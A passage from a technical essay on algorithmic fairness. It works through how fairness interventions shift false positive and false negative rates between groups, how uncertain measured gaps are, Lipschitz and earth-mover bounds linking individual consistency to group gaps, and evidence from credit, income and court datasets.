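| FNR, group B | 14/40 = 35% | 14/40 = 35% | 8/40 = 20% |
| FPR, group A | 12/40 = 30% | 8/40 = 20% | 12/40 = 30% |
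| FPR, group B | 12/60 = 20% | 12/60 = 20% | 18/60 = 30% |
| Creditworthy people refused | 26 | 35 | 20 |
| Defaulters approved | 24 | 20 | 30 |

Both models satisfy equalised odds exactly, and both reduce the FNR gap by 15 points and the FPR gap by 10. But the stricter model approves no more creditworthy people in group B and refuses nine more creditworthy people in group A. Philosophers and fairness researchers call this levelling down. The lenient model approves six more creditworthy people in group B, along with six more people who will default. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much a default harms the lender and the borrower.

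In *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, a baseline Lending Club model predicted default 2.8 times as often for the lowest income quartile as for the highest. After the intervention, the ratio was 0.97, but the share of borrowers predicted to default had risen from under 4% to about 40% in every quartile. Only 20% of borrowers defaulted, so the model must have wrongly predicted default for at least a quarter of those who repaid, compared with at most 5% before the intervention. Part of the increase may have come from a new rule for choosing cut-offs, introduced together with the fairness constraint.

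*Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested six interventions on a model that predicts which students at an Ontario college will succeed. A false positive in this model is a struggling student who never appears on an adviser's list. The interventions redistributed disparities between groups without consistently reducing them. Two favoured already advantaged groups because they used group size to define which groups were disadvantaged.

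### How each group's rates moved in 32 tasks

In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured whether each group's rates usually rise or fall when a fairness method is applied. They tested eight group-fairness methods on 32 tasks, each of which paired one of four model types with one of eight combinations of dataset and sensitive attribute. The datasets included Adult, COMPAS and German Credit. For each of the 256 combinations of method and task, they compared results with and without the method over 20 random data splits. A positive prediction was always the favourable one, such as good credit. The table restates their true positive rates as FNRs.

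| | Rose significantly | No significant change | Fell significantly |
|---|---|---|---|
| FNR, privileged group | 130 | 107 | 19 |
| FNR, unprivileged group | 11 | 103 | 142 |
| FPR, privileged group | 17 | 122 | 117 |
| FPR, unprivileged group | 156 | 93 | 7 |

Mitigation usually gave the unprivileged group more favourable decisions, both correct and incorrect, and the privileged group fewer. Chen and colleagues contrast this with earlier studies of images and text, in which mitigation tended to harm the better-off group without helping the worse-off one.

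The method that adjusts predictions to equalise error rates raised the average FNR across the 32 tasks from 29.6% to 34.0% in the privileged group and lowered it from 39.5% to 36.9% in the unprivileged group. The gap between the groups shrank from 9.9 points to 2.9, and more than three fifths of the reduction came from additional refusals in the privileged group.

Chen and colleagues call the pattern zero-sum, but their counts alone can't establish that. The counts treat each group separately, so they don't show how often one group's FNR rose in the same task in which the other's fell. The counts for each method imply that this happened in at least 30 of the 256 combinations, although the real number is probably much higher. Chen and colleagues also found that larger reductions in the gaps correlated with larger losses for the privileged group and larger gains for the unprivileged group.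 Some of that correlation is automatic, since a gap is the difference between the two groups' rates.

They then tried to avoid the losses by applying one method, MirrorFair, only to the unprivileged group and keeping the original predictions for everyone else. Compared with applying it to everybody, this raised the privileged group's true positive rate in 16 of the 32 tasks and lowered it in one. The unprivileged group's rate was the same in 31. But the gap in true positive rates was significantly larger in seven tasks and smaller in two. An evaluator who looked only at the gap would prefer applying MirrorFair to everybody, even though that refused more qualified people. The selective version harms individual fairness in a different way, because it applies different models to similar applicants from different groups.

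None of the eight methods aims at individual fairness, so these results can't predict what a graph Laplacian regulariser will do to each group.

### How uncertain the gaps are

Group error rates often depend on very few people. *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (2022) reports that German Credit has 310 women, 109 with bad credit, and 690 men, 191 with bad credit. A test fold with a fifth of the data therefore has about 22 women and 38 men with bad credit. If bad credit is the positive class, as the published error rates suggest, those 60 people determine the FNR gap.

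The standard error of a rate p measured on n people is √(p(1 − p)/n). At a rate of about 0.5, close to the FNR that Djiberou Mahamadou and colleagues reported for plain logistic regression, the standard error is 0.107 for the women and 0.081 for the men. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, 0.134, which gives a 95% interval of about ±26 points. A measured gap of 15 points would be compatible with a true gap from −11 to +41 points.

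The formula becomes unreliable when errors are rare. At IFDA's FPR of 0.047, a fold would contain about two false positives among its 40 women with good credit. In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) use a formula of this kind only if all four counts, here the right and wrong predictions in each group, are at least 30. Otherwise they simulate the range of rates that could plausibly have produced the counts. This gives a sounder interval but can't make up for too little data, and the interval for the FNR gap on one fold is about ±0.25.

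Some groups are too small for any disparity to be detectable. Ferrara and colleagues calculated that if a model refuses 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, for the data to show that the model disadvantages it.

Absolute gaps also tend to be too large. Even if the two groups' true error rates were equal, chance would make the measured rates differ, and taking the absolute value turns every such difference into a positive gap. With a standard error of 0.134 and no true gap, the absolute gap would average about 11 points. *De-biasing "bias" measurement* (Lum, Zhang and Bower, 2022) showed that many common measures of disparity overstate differences in this way. On one real dataset, the differences between groups were no longer statistically significant after this bias was corrected.

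Sex can't be recovered from German Credit, and no interval accounts for this. According to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022), women who are married, divorced or separated share a code with single men, so some of the 310 people labelled as women may be men.

### Pooling, pairing and larger datasets

In five-fold cross-validation, each person is in the test set exactly once, so the evaluator can add up the errors from all five folds before calculating any rates. The FNR gap is then computed from 109 women and 191 men, and its interval shrinks from ±0.26 to ±0.12. Averaging the five absolute gaps would keep the upward bias that each gap has because its fold is small. The pooled errors come from five separately trained models, so the result describes the training method rather than any one model.

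The interval for the change in the gap can be narrower still, because both models make decisions about the same people. People whom both models get right, or both get wrong, don't affect the change. Suppose that one model gets right and the other gets wrong 15% of the people with bad credit in each group, split about equally between the two directions. The pooled interval for the change is then about ±0.09. Treating the two models' gaps as independent would give about ±0.17.

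The evaluator can reuse the paired bootstrap described earlier for consistency. Each round draws people at random, with replacement, from each combination of group and true outcome, and keeps both models' decisions for each person together. The evaluator recalculates both gaps in each round and takes the middle 95% of the changes as the interval. If either gap is close to zero, the interval should be for the change in the signed gap, because absolute gaps are biased near zero.

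Testing each model's error-rate gap separately doesn't show whether the gap changed. Suppose the baseline has a gap of 13 points and the mitigated model a gap of 11, each with an interval of ±12. Only the baseline's gap is statistically significant, but the gaps differ by two points, which could easily be chance.

*The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* gives a test of equalised odds for a single model. It compares the number of errors in each group with the number expected if the groups had equal error rates. The lender's baseline has gaps of 15 and 10 points among 200 borrowers. Its test statistic is 4.1, below the 5% threshold of 6.0, so the test does not reject equal error rates.

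Retraining a model adds uncertainty that resampling the people in the test set does not capture. The same study trained two decision trees on German Credit that differed only in the range of settings the tuning procedure could search. One passed most of the fairness tests, while the other failed nearly all of them. To have enough data for the tests, the study also trained and tested its models on the same 1,000 people, so its error rates may be lower than they would be for new applicants.

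More data is the only complete solution. To measure a change to within 2 percentage points when 15% of people's predictions switch between right and wrong, the evaluator needs about 2,900 people with the relevant outcome in each group. Folktables, a collection of US census data, has about 1.6 million records for one common task, which is enough for large groups. But a random test set of 20,000 people from it included only five Alaska Native respondents, so the evaluator may have to sample small groups separately.

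### Four possible results

The evaluator can combine the change in consistency with the change in a group gap. The statements below apply when the baseline is the unregularised twin and the intervals for both changes exclude zero.

| Consistency | Group gap | What the evaluator can say |
|---|---|---|
| Up | Narrower | The penalty made treatment more consistent and narrowed this gap on these data. Greater consistency may not be the reason the gap narrowed. |
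| Up | Wider | The penalty made treatment more consistent but widened this gap. |
| Down | Narrower | The penalty narrowed this gap but failed at its main purpose. |
| Down | Wider | The penalty made both worse at this strength and cut-off. |

The FPR and FNR gaps each need their own row, since one can narrow while the other widens. If the interval for a change includes zero, the evaluator should report the interval and can say only that the data don't show the direction of the change.

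A useless intervention can produce even the best of these results. When Oldfield and colleagues applied a method to German Credit, it changed the labels of the 300 people with bad credit to good, so all 1,000 people had the same label. Label consistency rose from 0.66 to 1, and the difference between the groups' shares of good credit fell from 7.5 percentage points to zero. A model trained on those labels that learned to approve everyone would also have no FPR or FNR gap.

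A reader can detect such cases, and check the evaluator's conclusion, if the report includes at least these numbers:

- for each model, the number of people approved and refused in each group, separately for each true outcome
- for each group and outcome, how many people the mitigated model newly got right and how many it newly got wrong
- both models' consistency scores, with the rule for choosing similar pairs
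- 95% intervals for the changes in consistency, FPR gap and FNR gap
- the cut-off for each model and the baseline used

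## When consistent treatment narrows group gaps, and when it widens them

A fairness penalty changes how a model treats similar people, but a group gap is measured over everyone in both groups. The penalty can reliably affect the gap only if some people in one group count as similar to people in the other. Dwork and colleagues used this idea to derive a limit on how differently a consistent model can score two groups.

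### A limit on the gap in mean scores

Suppose the lender rates applicants' finances on an index from 0 to 1, and the distance between two applicants is the difference between their indices. Three applicants from group A have indices of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, and three from group B have 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Matching them in order gives distances of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, an average of 0.133. No other matching has a lower average. The lowest average is called the *earth mover's distance* between the groups, W(A, B). The name comes from picturing each group as a pile of earth and measuring the least work needed to reshape one into the other. If the groups differ in size, each gets a total weight of 1, and the matching can split a person's weight between several people in the other group.

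If the model satisfies the Lipschitz condition with constant L, the scores of each matched pair differ by at most L times the distance between them. Averaging over the pairs gives

|mean score in A − mean score in B| ≤ L · W(A, B)

With L = 1, the mean scores of these two groups can differ by at most 0.133. Dwork and colleagues proved that some model reaches this limit, provided no two people are more than 1 apart. Here, a model that uses the index as the score reaches it, with means of 0.533 and 0.4.

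Another of their examples shows how weak the limit can be. A metric that tracks credit scores splits a population of 1,000 into two clusters of nearly identical people. The protected group has 100 members, and the cluster with weaker credit contains 90 of them and 90 of the other 900 people. A lender that advertises its better loan only to the stronger cluster reaches 10% of the protected group and 90% of everyone else. It treats similar people alike, so if the clusters are 1 apart, it satisfies the condition with L = 1. The earth mover's distance and the gap are both 0.8. Dwork and colleagues add that a hostile lender could drive away most of the protected group but few other customers by showing the weaker cluster an offensive advertisement instead.

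### The same limit within each true outcome

Mean scores over whole groups bear on selection rates. For error rates, the evaluator has to compare defaulters with defaulters and people who repaid with people who repaid. The same matching argument works within each outcome:

|mean score of A's defaulters − mean score of B's defaulters| ≤ L · W₀

|mean score of A's repayers − mean score of B's repayers| ≤ L · W₁

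W₀ is the earth mover's distance between the two groups' defaulters, and W₁ is the distance between the people who repaid.

These distances can be zero even if the groups differ overall. Suppose 80% of group A and 40% of group B repaid, everyone who repaid has an index of 0.8, and everyone who defaulted has an index of 0.3. The overall distance is 0.2, because 40% of the weight has to move by 0.5. But W₀ and W₁ are both zero, so a model that uses only the index can't have a gap in error rates between the groups.

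The reverse is also possible. Dwork and colleagues describe a culture that steers its most talented students towards engineering and the less talented towards finance, while the rest of society does the opposite. Suppose this sorting is complete and half of each group studied each subject. The groups then have the same mix of subjects, so the overall distance is zero. An employer that hires everyone who studied finance selects half of each group, but it misses every talented person from that culture and none from the rest of society, so the FNR gap is 100 percentage points.

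Whether the limit is useful depends on both L and the distance:

| Distance between the groups' defaulters | Largest gap in mean score, L = 1 | Largest gap in mean score, L = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 1.20, so no limit |

A limit of 1 or more doesn't rule out a gap of any size, but it doesn't mean there is a gap, because a model can treat two very different groups alike.

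A graph Laplacian regulariser doesn't guarantee any particular L, so the evaluator has to measure the mitigated model's largest Lipschitz ratio. Estimates of W₀ and W₁ from small samples tend to be too high, because two samples from the same population never match perfectly.

### What a cut-off does to the limit

The limit applies to scores, but a cut-off can turn a tiny difference in scores into the largest possible gap in error rates. Suppose every defaulter in group A scores 0.49 and every defaulter in group B scores 0.51. The mean scores differ by only 0.02, but a cut-off of 0.5 gives a false positive rate of zero in group A and 100% in group B. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2024) use the established term "threshold effect" for the very different treatment of people just above and just below a cut-off in *Equalised Odds Is Not Equal Individual Odds*.

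Random decisions restore the limit. If the lender approves each applicant with a probability equal to their score, a group's expected FPR is the mean score of its defaulters. The lender can randomise in several ways, with different side effects:

| Decision rule | Expected FPR, A | Expected FPR, B | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut-off of 0.5 | 0% | 100% | The gap is 100 points every time |
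| Separate draw for each applicant | 49% | 51% | People with identical scores often get different decisions |
| One shared cut-off, drawn between 0 and 1 | 49% | 51% | In 2% of draws the gap is 100 points, otherwise zero |
| One shared cut-off, drawn between 0.4 and 0.6 | 45% | 55% | In 10% of draws the gap is 100 points, otherwise zero |

The last rule leaves decisions certain for anyone who scores below 0.4 or above 0.6, but it weakens the limit on the gap. Zuo and Khalili (2026), in *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification*, proved that a random cut-off satisfies the Lipschitz condition if its probability density stays below a ceiling. They studied people who change their features in response to the rule, but the same reasoning applies here. A cut-off drawn evenly from a range of width 0.2 has a density of 5, so the probability of approval can change five times as fast as the score,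 and the limit on the gap is five times as large.

Lecture slides from Duke University add that this kind of fairness holds only before the random draw, after which an individual may still get an arbitrarily unfair result. A shared cut-off has the same problem at group level. A lender that draws the cut-off once and keeps it for a year will have either no gap or a gap of 100 points throughout.

When approval is randomised, its probability also has to change smoothly with the score. To equalise odds, Hardt and colleagues gave each group two cut-off scores and approved everyone between those scores with the same probability. When Small and colleagues examined this method on credit scores, white applicants with scores of 25 and 49.5 both had a 50% chance of a loan, although the first was 6.6 times as likely to default. An applicant with a score of 24.5 had no chance, despite being only 1.03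 times as likely to default as the one with 25. Small and colleagues replaced these jumps in probability with continuous curves of limited slope, chosen to preserve equalised odds.

### Two cases with opposite results

Perfect consistency can either create a group gap or remove one, as two small cases show. In both, a model flags people as likely to reoffend, and a flag counts as a positive prediction.

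In the first case, ten similar people from group A form one cluster, and ten similar people from group B form another, far from the first. Two people in group A and eight in group B are actually positive. The baseline model classifies all twenty correctly, perhaps because it uses small differences that the evaluator's similarity measure ignores. The mitigated model gives everyone in a cluster its majority label, so it flags nobody in group A and everybody in group B.

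The second case is a single cluster of ten similar people, five from each group, whose true labels are all negative. The baseline wrongly flags three people from group B, while the mitigated model flags nobody.

| | Case 1, baseline | Case 1, mitigated | Case 2, baseline | Case 2, mitigated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs with the same prediction | 58/90 = 0.64 | 90/90 = 1 | 24/45 = 0.53 | 45/45 = 1 |
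| FPR, group A | 0/8 | 0/8 | 0/5 | 0/5 |
| FPR, group B | 0/2 | 2/2 | 3/5 | 0/5 |
| FNR, group A | 0/2 | 2/2 | – | – |
| FNR, group B | 0/8 | 0/8 | – | – |
| FPR gap | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0 |
| FNR gap | 0 | 1 | – | – |
| Correct predictions | 20/20 | 16/20 | 7/10 | 10/10 |
| Similar pairs with one person from each group | 0/90 | 0/90 | 25/45 | 25/45 |

An evaluator who looked only at consistency would report a large gain in both cases. In the first case, the normalised fairness gain over similar pairs would be +1, the maximum, while both group gaps went from the best possible value to the worst.

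The conditional limit explains why the two cases differ. Once everyone in a cluster gets the same prediction, a group's FPR is the share of its true negatives in flagged clusters. In the first case, the two groups' true negatives are in different clusters, so W₀ is large and the limit allows a large gap. In the second, they share a cluster, so W₀ is close to zero and equal treatment within the cluster allows almost no gap.

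The cut-off widens the gaps in the first case. If the penalty pulls everyone's score to their cluster's average, people in group A score 0.2 and people in group B score 0.8. Flagging people at random with those probabilities would give expected FPR and FNR gaps of 0.6, compared with 1 under the cut-off. That is still much worse than the baseline, which had no gaps.

The second case depends on the baseline's errors as well as on the similar pairs. Suppose the baseline had wrongly flagged two people from each group. Flagging nobody would still raise pair agreement from 0.47 to 1, but the FPR gap would be zero both before and after.

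The gap can also close because errors rise in the group that had fewer. If the baseline had flagged all five people from group B and one from group A, a mitigated model that followed the cluster's majority would flag all ten. The FPR gap would fall from 0.8 to zero because four more people in group A were wrongly flagged.

Gains in consistency narrow group gaps when the pairs of similar individuals include members of different groups and the baseline's errors depend on group membership. If similar pairs stay within groups, the penalty makes predictions more uniform within each group, and differences between groups can remain or grow.

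### Checks to run before training

The evaluator should start by calculating the share of similar pairs that contain one person from each group. This requires only the similarity rule and the group labels, so the evaluator can rule out an unsuitable similarity graph before training a model. Because error rates are calculated among people with the same true outcome, the evaluator should repeat the calculation for pairs in which both people's true outcomes are negative and for pairs in which both are positive.

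The share of similar pairs that cross group lines needs to be compared with the share among all possible pairs. In German Credit, with 310 recorded women and 690 recorded men, that share is 43%. If only 10% of the similar pairs crossed group lines, the penalty would mostly compare men with men and women with women.

A high share of cross-group links is encouraging but can hide people who have no similar person in the other group. If the baseline's false positives are concentrated among these people, the penalty can't correct them by comparison with the other group. The evaluator should also report how many people in each group have no cross-group links. Altered copies can't replace this check, because swapping a person's sex always creates a cross-group pair, whether or not real men and women resemble each other.

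A second check uses the baseline's predictions to test whether its errors follow group membership. The evaluator takes the cross-group similar pairs in which both people are true negatives and calculates

(pairs with only the B member flagged − pairs with only the A member flagged) / all such pairs

In the second case above, the baseline flags only the B member in 15 of the 25 pairs and never only the A member, so the result is 0.6. In the version with two errors in each group, the counts are 6 and 6, and the result is zero. Both results equal the FPR gap because every true negative in one group is linked to every true negative in the other. In real data, the result and the gap will usually differ. A large FPR gap alongside a result near zero suggests that the gap comes from people whose features differ between the groups, so smoothing over similar people is unlikely to close it.

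### The argument that group fairness requires unequal treatment

Many researchers hold that individual and group fairness conflict, and the usual argument concerns models that engineers adjust separately for each group. Suppose one applicant from group A and one from group B have identical finances and a score of 0.47. To approve more creditworthy people in group B, the lender lowers that group's cut-off to 0.45 and leaves group A's at 0.5. Only the applicant from group B gets the loan. The distance between the applicants is zero but their decisions differ by 1, which violates the Lipschitz condition for any constant.

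Benítez-Peña and colleagues put the argument in general terms. They consider an adjustment T that takes a person's prediction ŷ and group s, and changes the original predictions as little as possible while making them independent of group. If the original predictions weren't already independent, T has to use group membership. So for some prediction ŷ,

T(ŷ, A) ≠ T(ŷ, B)

and two people with the same original prediction get different results.

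Their final step assumes that these two people also have identical features, but people with quite different finances can get the same score. If no one in one group were similar to anyone in the other, adjusting the groups separately would not break consistency between them. The conflict is greatest where the groups overlap, which is also where consistency is most likely to narrow a gap without separate adjustments.

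Wu, Blume and Yeung (2025), in *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice*, make the same point about COMPAS, the tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Defendants with the same score get the same classification under a single cut-off, but may get different ones if each group has its own cut-off. Wu, Blume and Yeung add that separate cut-offs may still be justified if the data are historically biased against one group, because the same score may then mean different risks for different groups.

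Several proposed compromises leave part of this conflict unresolved. Small and colleagues use smooth curves to protect similar people within a group, but they assume that people from different groups are never similar. Zuo and Khalili can add equal selection rates to their method, but they then choose a separate distribution of cut-offs for each group. Dwork and colleagues suggested enforcing the Lipschitz condition within each group and relaxing it between groups. Their procedure matches members of one group to members of the other, keeping the average distance between matches as small as possible, and treats the first group's members like their matches. The average violation of the condition between groups is then no larger than this average distance.

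The argument shows that one way of equalising groups conflicts with individual fairness, but not that every way does. In the second worked case, a rule that ignored group membership reduced the FPR gap from 0.6 to zero and also made the treatment of similar people more consistent.

### Changing what counts as similar

Binns (2019) argues in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* that the conflict comes from "the blunt application of fairness measures" and not from opposing principles. Choosing a measure of similarity means deciding which differences between people are legitimate, and the same decision should guide the choice of group measure.

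Binns illustrates this with college admissions. Suppose the admissions panel concludes that unjust obstacles lower group A applicants' scores on the SAT, a US admissions test, by an average of 100 points. It can treat a group A applicant with 1500 points as similar to a group B applicant with 1600. If the panel instead believes the difference reflects personal choices, it should compare the raw scores.

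| Assumed cause of the difference | Individual measure | Group measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal choices | Distance between raw features | Equal calibration |
| Unjust structures | Distance adjusted for group | Equal selection rates |

Equal calibration means that a given predicted risk, such as 30%, corresponds to the same actual rate in both groups. Binns finds a conflict only between measures from different rows, such as raw distance and equal selection rates. Two group measures can conflict in the same way, as equal false positive rates and equal calibration did in the dispute over COMPAS.

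Adjusting the metric can reconcile the two kinds of fairness. If group A's SAT scores are 1400 and 1500 and group B's are 1500 and 1600, the earth mover's distance between the groups is 100 points. Adding 100 points to group A's scores reduces the distance to zero, and any model that satisfies the Lipschitz condition under the new metric must give both groups the same mean score. Dwork and colleagues proposed a general version, which looks for the metric closest to the original that brings the groups near each other.

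This reply turns the disagreement into one about which metric to use, but doesn't settle it. An applicant from group B who loses a place to someone with a lower raw score may reject the adjustment. Binns accepts that such complaints can arise under an adjusted individual measure too. The evaluator therefore has to choose the metric and explain the choice before comparing models, because almost any result could look fair under some metric.

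Equal selection rates also don't imply equal error rates. When the groups repay at different rates, as in the lender's test data, equalising selection rates must leave a gap in at least one error rate, unless the model no longer distinguishes people who repay from people who default. Someone who attributes the difference in recorded repayment to injustice might accept that gap because they consider the recorded outcomes unfair.

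### Removing the effect of the protected attribute

In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing*, Leininger, Rittel and Bothmann (2025) apply the adjustment to outcomes as well as features. They judge similarity in a "fictitious and normatively desired" (FiND) world, where a protected attribute, such as race, has no direct or indirect causal effect on the outcome.

One of their methods approximates this world by moving people to the same rank in the other group's distribution. If an applicant has more debt than 70% of their own group, the method assigns them a debt level higher than that of 70% of the other group. It makes similar changes to every other variable that the protected attribute affects, including the outcome.

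In the ideal case, the features and outcomes together carry no information about group membership. Defaulters then have the same distribution of features in both groups, and so do people who repaid. W₀ and W₁ are both zero, so any model based on these features satisfies equalised odds. Even a hard cut-off can't create a gap, because the score distributions for each outcome are identical across groups.

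In simulations averaged over 25 runs, models trained and tested on the original data had a gap between groups of 21.8 percentage points in false positive rates and 4.6 points in false negative rates. One adjustment method reduced these gaps to 2.8 and 1.6 points, and the other reduced them to 3.6 and 2.6 points. The pattern was similar in real mortgage applications.

The smaller gaps are in error rates measured against adjusted outcomes, so they don't show how often the model would be wrong about the outcomes lenders recorded. An evaluator who uses this approach should report error rates against both the adjusted and the recorded outcomes.

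The approach also needs a correct causal model and a strong moral premise. Leininger and colleagues justify equal rates of good outcomes in the imagined world by assuming that real differences between groups come entirely from historical discrimination and biased data collection. They mention a variant that leaves some causal effects in place if society considers them legitimate. Outcomes could then still differ between groups, so equal selection rates would not necessarily follow.

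### When counterfactual fairness implies a group criterion

Counterfactual fairness takes a similar causal view of one person at a time. It requires a model to give a person the same prediction it would have given if they had belonged to a different group, so the similar pair is the person and their counterfactual self. Unlike an attribute swap, this counterfactual also changes everything that group membership causes, such as income or schooling.

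Researchers disagree about what counterfactual fairness implies for groups. *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), which introduced the criterion, gives conditions under which it leads to equal selection rates. Suppose a feature X equals αA + e, where A is the group, α is the size of its effect and e is everything else about the person. If e is independent of A, a model that uses only e is counterfactually fair and selects people from each group at the same rate.

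Rosenblatt and Witter (2022), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*, claimed that the two criteria are practically equivalent. To prove that counterfactual fairness implies equal selection rates, they assume that the hidden traits behind a prediction are independent of group membership. For the converse, they take any model with equal selection rates and treat its predictions as the hidden traits, so the prediction can't change when the group does.

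Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, objects that calling a prediction a hidden trait doesn't make it a real cause. In Silva's counterexample, the model scores people by how many standard deviations they are above or below their own group's average, so both groups have the same distribution of scores. But someone who scores 1 in their own group might have scored differently in the other. If the correlation between people's actual and counterfactual positions is ρ, that person's expected counterfactual score is ρ, not 1. We can't determine ρ from real data, because nobody appears in both groups.

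Silva also shows that counterfactual fairness need not imply equal selection rates. For example, a model may use traits that differ between groups even though group membership doesn't cause them. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) proves that counterfactual fairness does imply equal selection rates in a model of university admissions without confounding (hidden common causes). Silva's objection doesn't contradict this result, which holds only under the stated causal assumptions.

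For error rates, the most useful result comes from Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. They proved that the group criterion equivalent to counterfactual fairness depends on how bias entered the data:

- With measurement error, group membership affects the recorded outcome but not the true one, as when police are more likely to record crimes by one group. The equivalent criterion is equal selection rates.
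- With selection on the label, both group membership and the outcome affect who enters the data. For example, sick people and wealthier people may be more likely to have a laboratory test. The equivalent criterion is equalised odds.
- With selection on predictors, group membership and other features affect who enters the data, as when people choose a bank partly because of their finances. The equivalent criterion is calibration.

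The test used the Adult dataset with a simulated protected group and three artificial biases. The table shows the differences between groups for a counterfactually fair model, where zero means the model meets the criterion.

| Group criterion | Measurement error | Selection on the label | Selection on predictors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | −0.0005 | 0.1321 | 0.1428 |
| Equalised odds | 0.0906 | −0.0021 | 0.0789 |
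| Calibration | −0.8158 | 0.2225 | 0.0040 |

Under each source of bias, the model nearly satisfies the predicted criterion and misses the other two. This pattern fits the theory, although the equalised odds figures are signed, so opposite FPR and FNR gaps could cancel out.

A lender's records of past borrowers often involve selection on predictors, because the lender chose those borrowers based on their finances. In that case, even a counterfactually fair model could have unequal error rates across groups.

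The theorem also requires that group membership have no real effect on the outcome through the features. If discrimination lowers people's incomes and lower incomes make loans harder to repay, this assumption fails and the theorem guarantees none of the three criteria.

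## Evidence from credit, income and court data

Most researchers study individual and group fairness separately, as Benítez-Peña and colleagues point out, so few experiments measure both on the same models. Three exceptions use some of the standard datasets on credit (German Credit), income (Adult) and reoffending (COMPAS). Their results conflict, partly because each uses a different measure of individual fairness.

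### Training on anonymised records

The clearest divergence between individual and group fairness comes from an experiment on anonymisation, which is meant to protect privacy rather than make models fairer. In *Fair Play for Individuals, Foul Play for Groups*, Arcolezi, Alishahi and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on anonymised data with models trained on the original data. Anonymisation replaces exact values with broader ones, such as an age of 34 with "30–39", and deletes unusual records. Under *k-anonymity*, every record must match at least k − 1 others on every attribute that could help identify someone. The researchers also tested two stricter rules. *ℓ-diversity*, with ℓ set to 2, requires each set of matching records to contain both outcomes. *t-closeness* limits how far the mix of outcomes in each set can differ from the mix in the whole dataset.

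The researchers treated every attribute except the outcome as identifying, allowed the procedure to delete up to 20% of records, and raised k from 1, which leaves the data unchanged, to 100. The main models used XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, with default settings. Each result averages 40 runs, with 80% of the data used for training and 20% for testing. The baseline at k = 1 is close to an unregularised twin, since only the anonymisation differs. But they coarsened the test records in the same way as the training records, so the two models made predictions from different descriptions of people.

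Their similarity score averages the differences between each person's prediction and those of their 100 nearest neighbours, giving closer neighbours more weight. Zero is the best value. On Adult, the score improved as k rose and was nearly zero from k = 10 onwards. The gaps between men and women grew:

| Adult, men and women | Original data | k = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in true positive rates | 0.2 | nearly 0.8 |
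| Gap in selection rates | 0.38 | almost 0.68 |

A positive here is an income above the median. A gap of 0.8 means the model correctly classifies at least 80% of the high earners of one sex and at most 20% of those of the other. The paper calls this measure the equalised odds difference, but its formula uses only true positive rates, so it leaves out false positives and equals the FNR gap in size.

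According to the abstract, anonymisation can worsen group fairness by up to four orders of magnitude (10,000 times), but the rise from 0.2 to 0.8 is fourfold. No gap can exceed 1, so a 10,000-fold increase would have to start from a gap of 0.0001 or less. A ratio to such a small number would be a poor measure of harm.

One of the consistency measures also has a sign error. Its printed formula gives the share of neighbours who receive the same prediction, but Arcolezi and colleagues report a fall in the measure as an improvement. Anyone who applied the formula would reach the opposite conclusion. The code probably counts disagreements instead, because making records identical should increase agreement.

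### Why identical records can widen a gap

A deterministic model gives the same prediction to any two people with identical records. Anonymisation creates many such pairs, so a similarity score calculated on the coarsened records improves even if the model treats people no more fairly. Arcolezi and colleagues attribute the improvement mainly to this loss of detail, warn that it may not reflect "genuine improvements in equitable treatment", and recommend auditing individual cases. An evaluator could also choose each person's neighbours using the original data, to check whether people with similar original records get more similar predictions after anonymisation.

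The same loss of detail can hurt one group more than the other. Suppose a woman with a high income and several women with low incomes have different occupations and working hours, but broad categories make their records identical. The model has to make the same prediction for all of them, and because most have low incomes, it predicts a low income. The woman with the high income becomes a false negative. Men in the corresponding category may mostly have high incomes, so the model predicts a high income for all of them, and those with low incomes become false positives.

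Sex was one of the attributes on which records had to match. Unless the procedure removed it altogether, people with identical records all had the same sex, so anonymisation never forced a man and a woman to be treated equally. In theory, consistency can leave group gaps in place or widen them under these conditions. Arcolezi and colleagues give a broader explanation, that coarsening and deletion distort the relationship between group, features and outcome. They did not test the two mechanisms separately.

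### How far the result extends

The gaps between groups widened similarly with XGBoost, random forests, neural networks and another tree-based method, and in random samples containing between 10% and 100% of the data. For race on Adult, the gaps in true positive and selection rates rose only slightly, and only at some values of k. On COMPAS and on ACSIncome, a larger census dataset, at least two of the three group measures (the gaps in true positive rate, selection rate and accuracy) got worse for both sex and race. The results for these two datasets appear only as graphs.

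In the COMPAS experiments, the models predicted whether a defendant's COMPAS risk score was above 3, not whether the defendant reoffended. Their error rates therefore measure how well they matched another risk tool, whose scores may already differ between groups even when people behave the same way.

The individual fairness results also depended on the measure. On Adult, under k-anonymity with k between 2 and 50, the similarity score improved, but the largest Lipschitz ratio computed only over each person's nearest neighbours got worse. The paper contradicts itself about ACSIncome, reporting both that the similarity score generally worsened there and that it improved on all three datasets.

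The main Adult result also uses an unfavourable income threshold. The model predicts whether income exceeds the median, rather than the usual $50,000. When Arcolezi and colleagues moved the threshold between the 10th and 90th percentiles, the group gaps peaked near the middle, while the similarity scores stayed fairly stable. They recommend a threshold below the 30th or above the 70th percentile. That would usually reduce the measured gap, but it also changes what the model predicts, so a lender can't adopt it just to get a better fairness score.

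Another test kept k at 10 and allowed the procedure to delete between 10% and 50% of records. More deletion tended to worsen all three individual measures. The group gaps showed no consistent pattern, though the gaps for race on the Adult dataset narrowed slightly at moderate levels of deletion. Individual measures can therefore worsen while group gaps narrow, and the reverse can also happen.

### The generalised entropy index

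Other researchers describe a model as individually fair if its benefits are evenly spread. The *generalised entropy index* measures how unevenly a quantity is distributed across a population. Economists developed it to study income, and Speicher and colleagues proposed it as a fairness measure for machine learning in 2018. They gave each person a benefit of

bᵢ = ŷᵢ − yᵢ + 1

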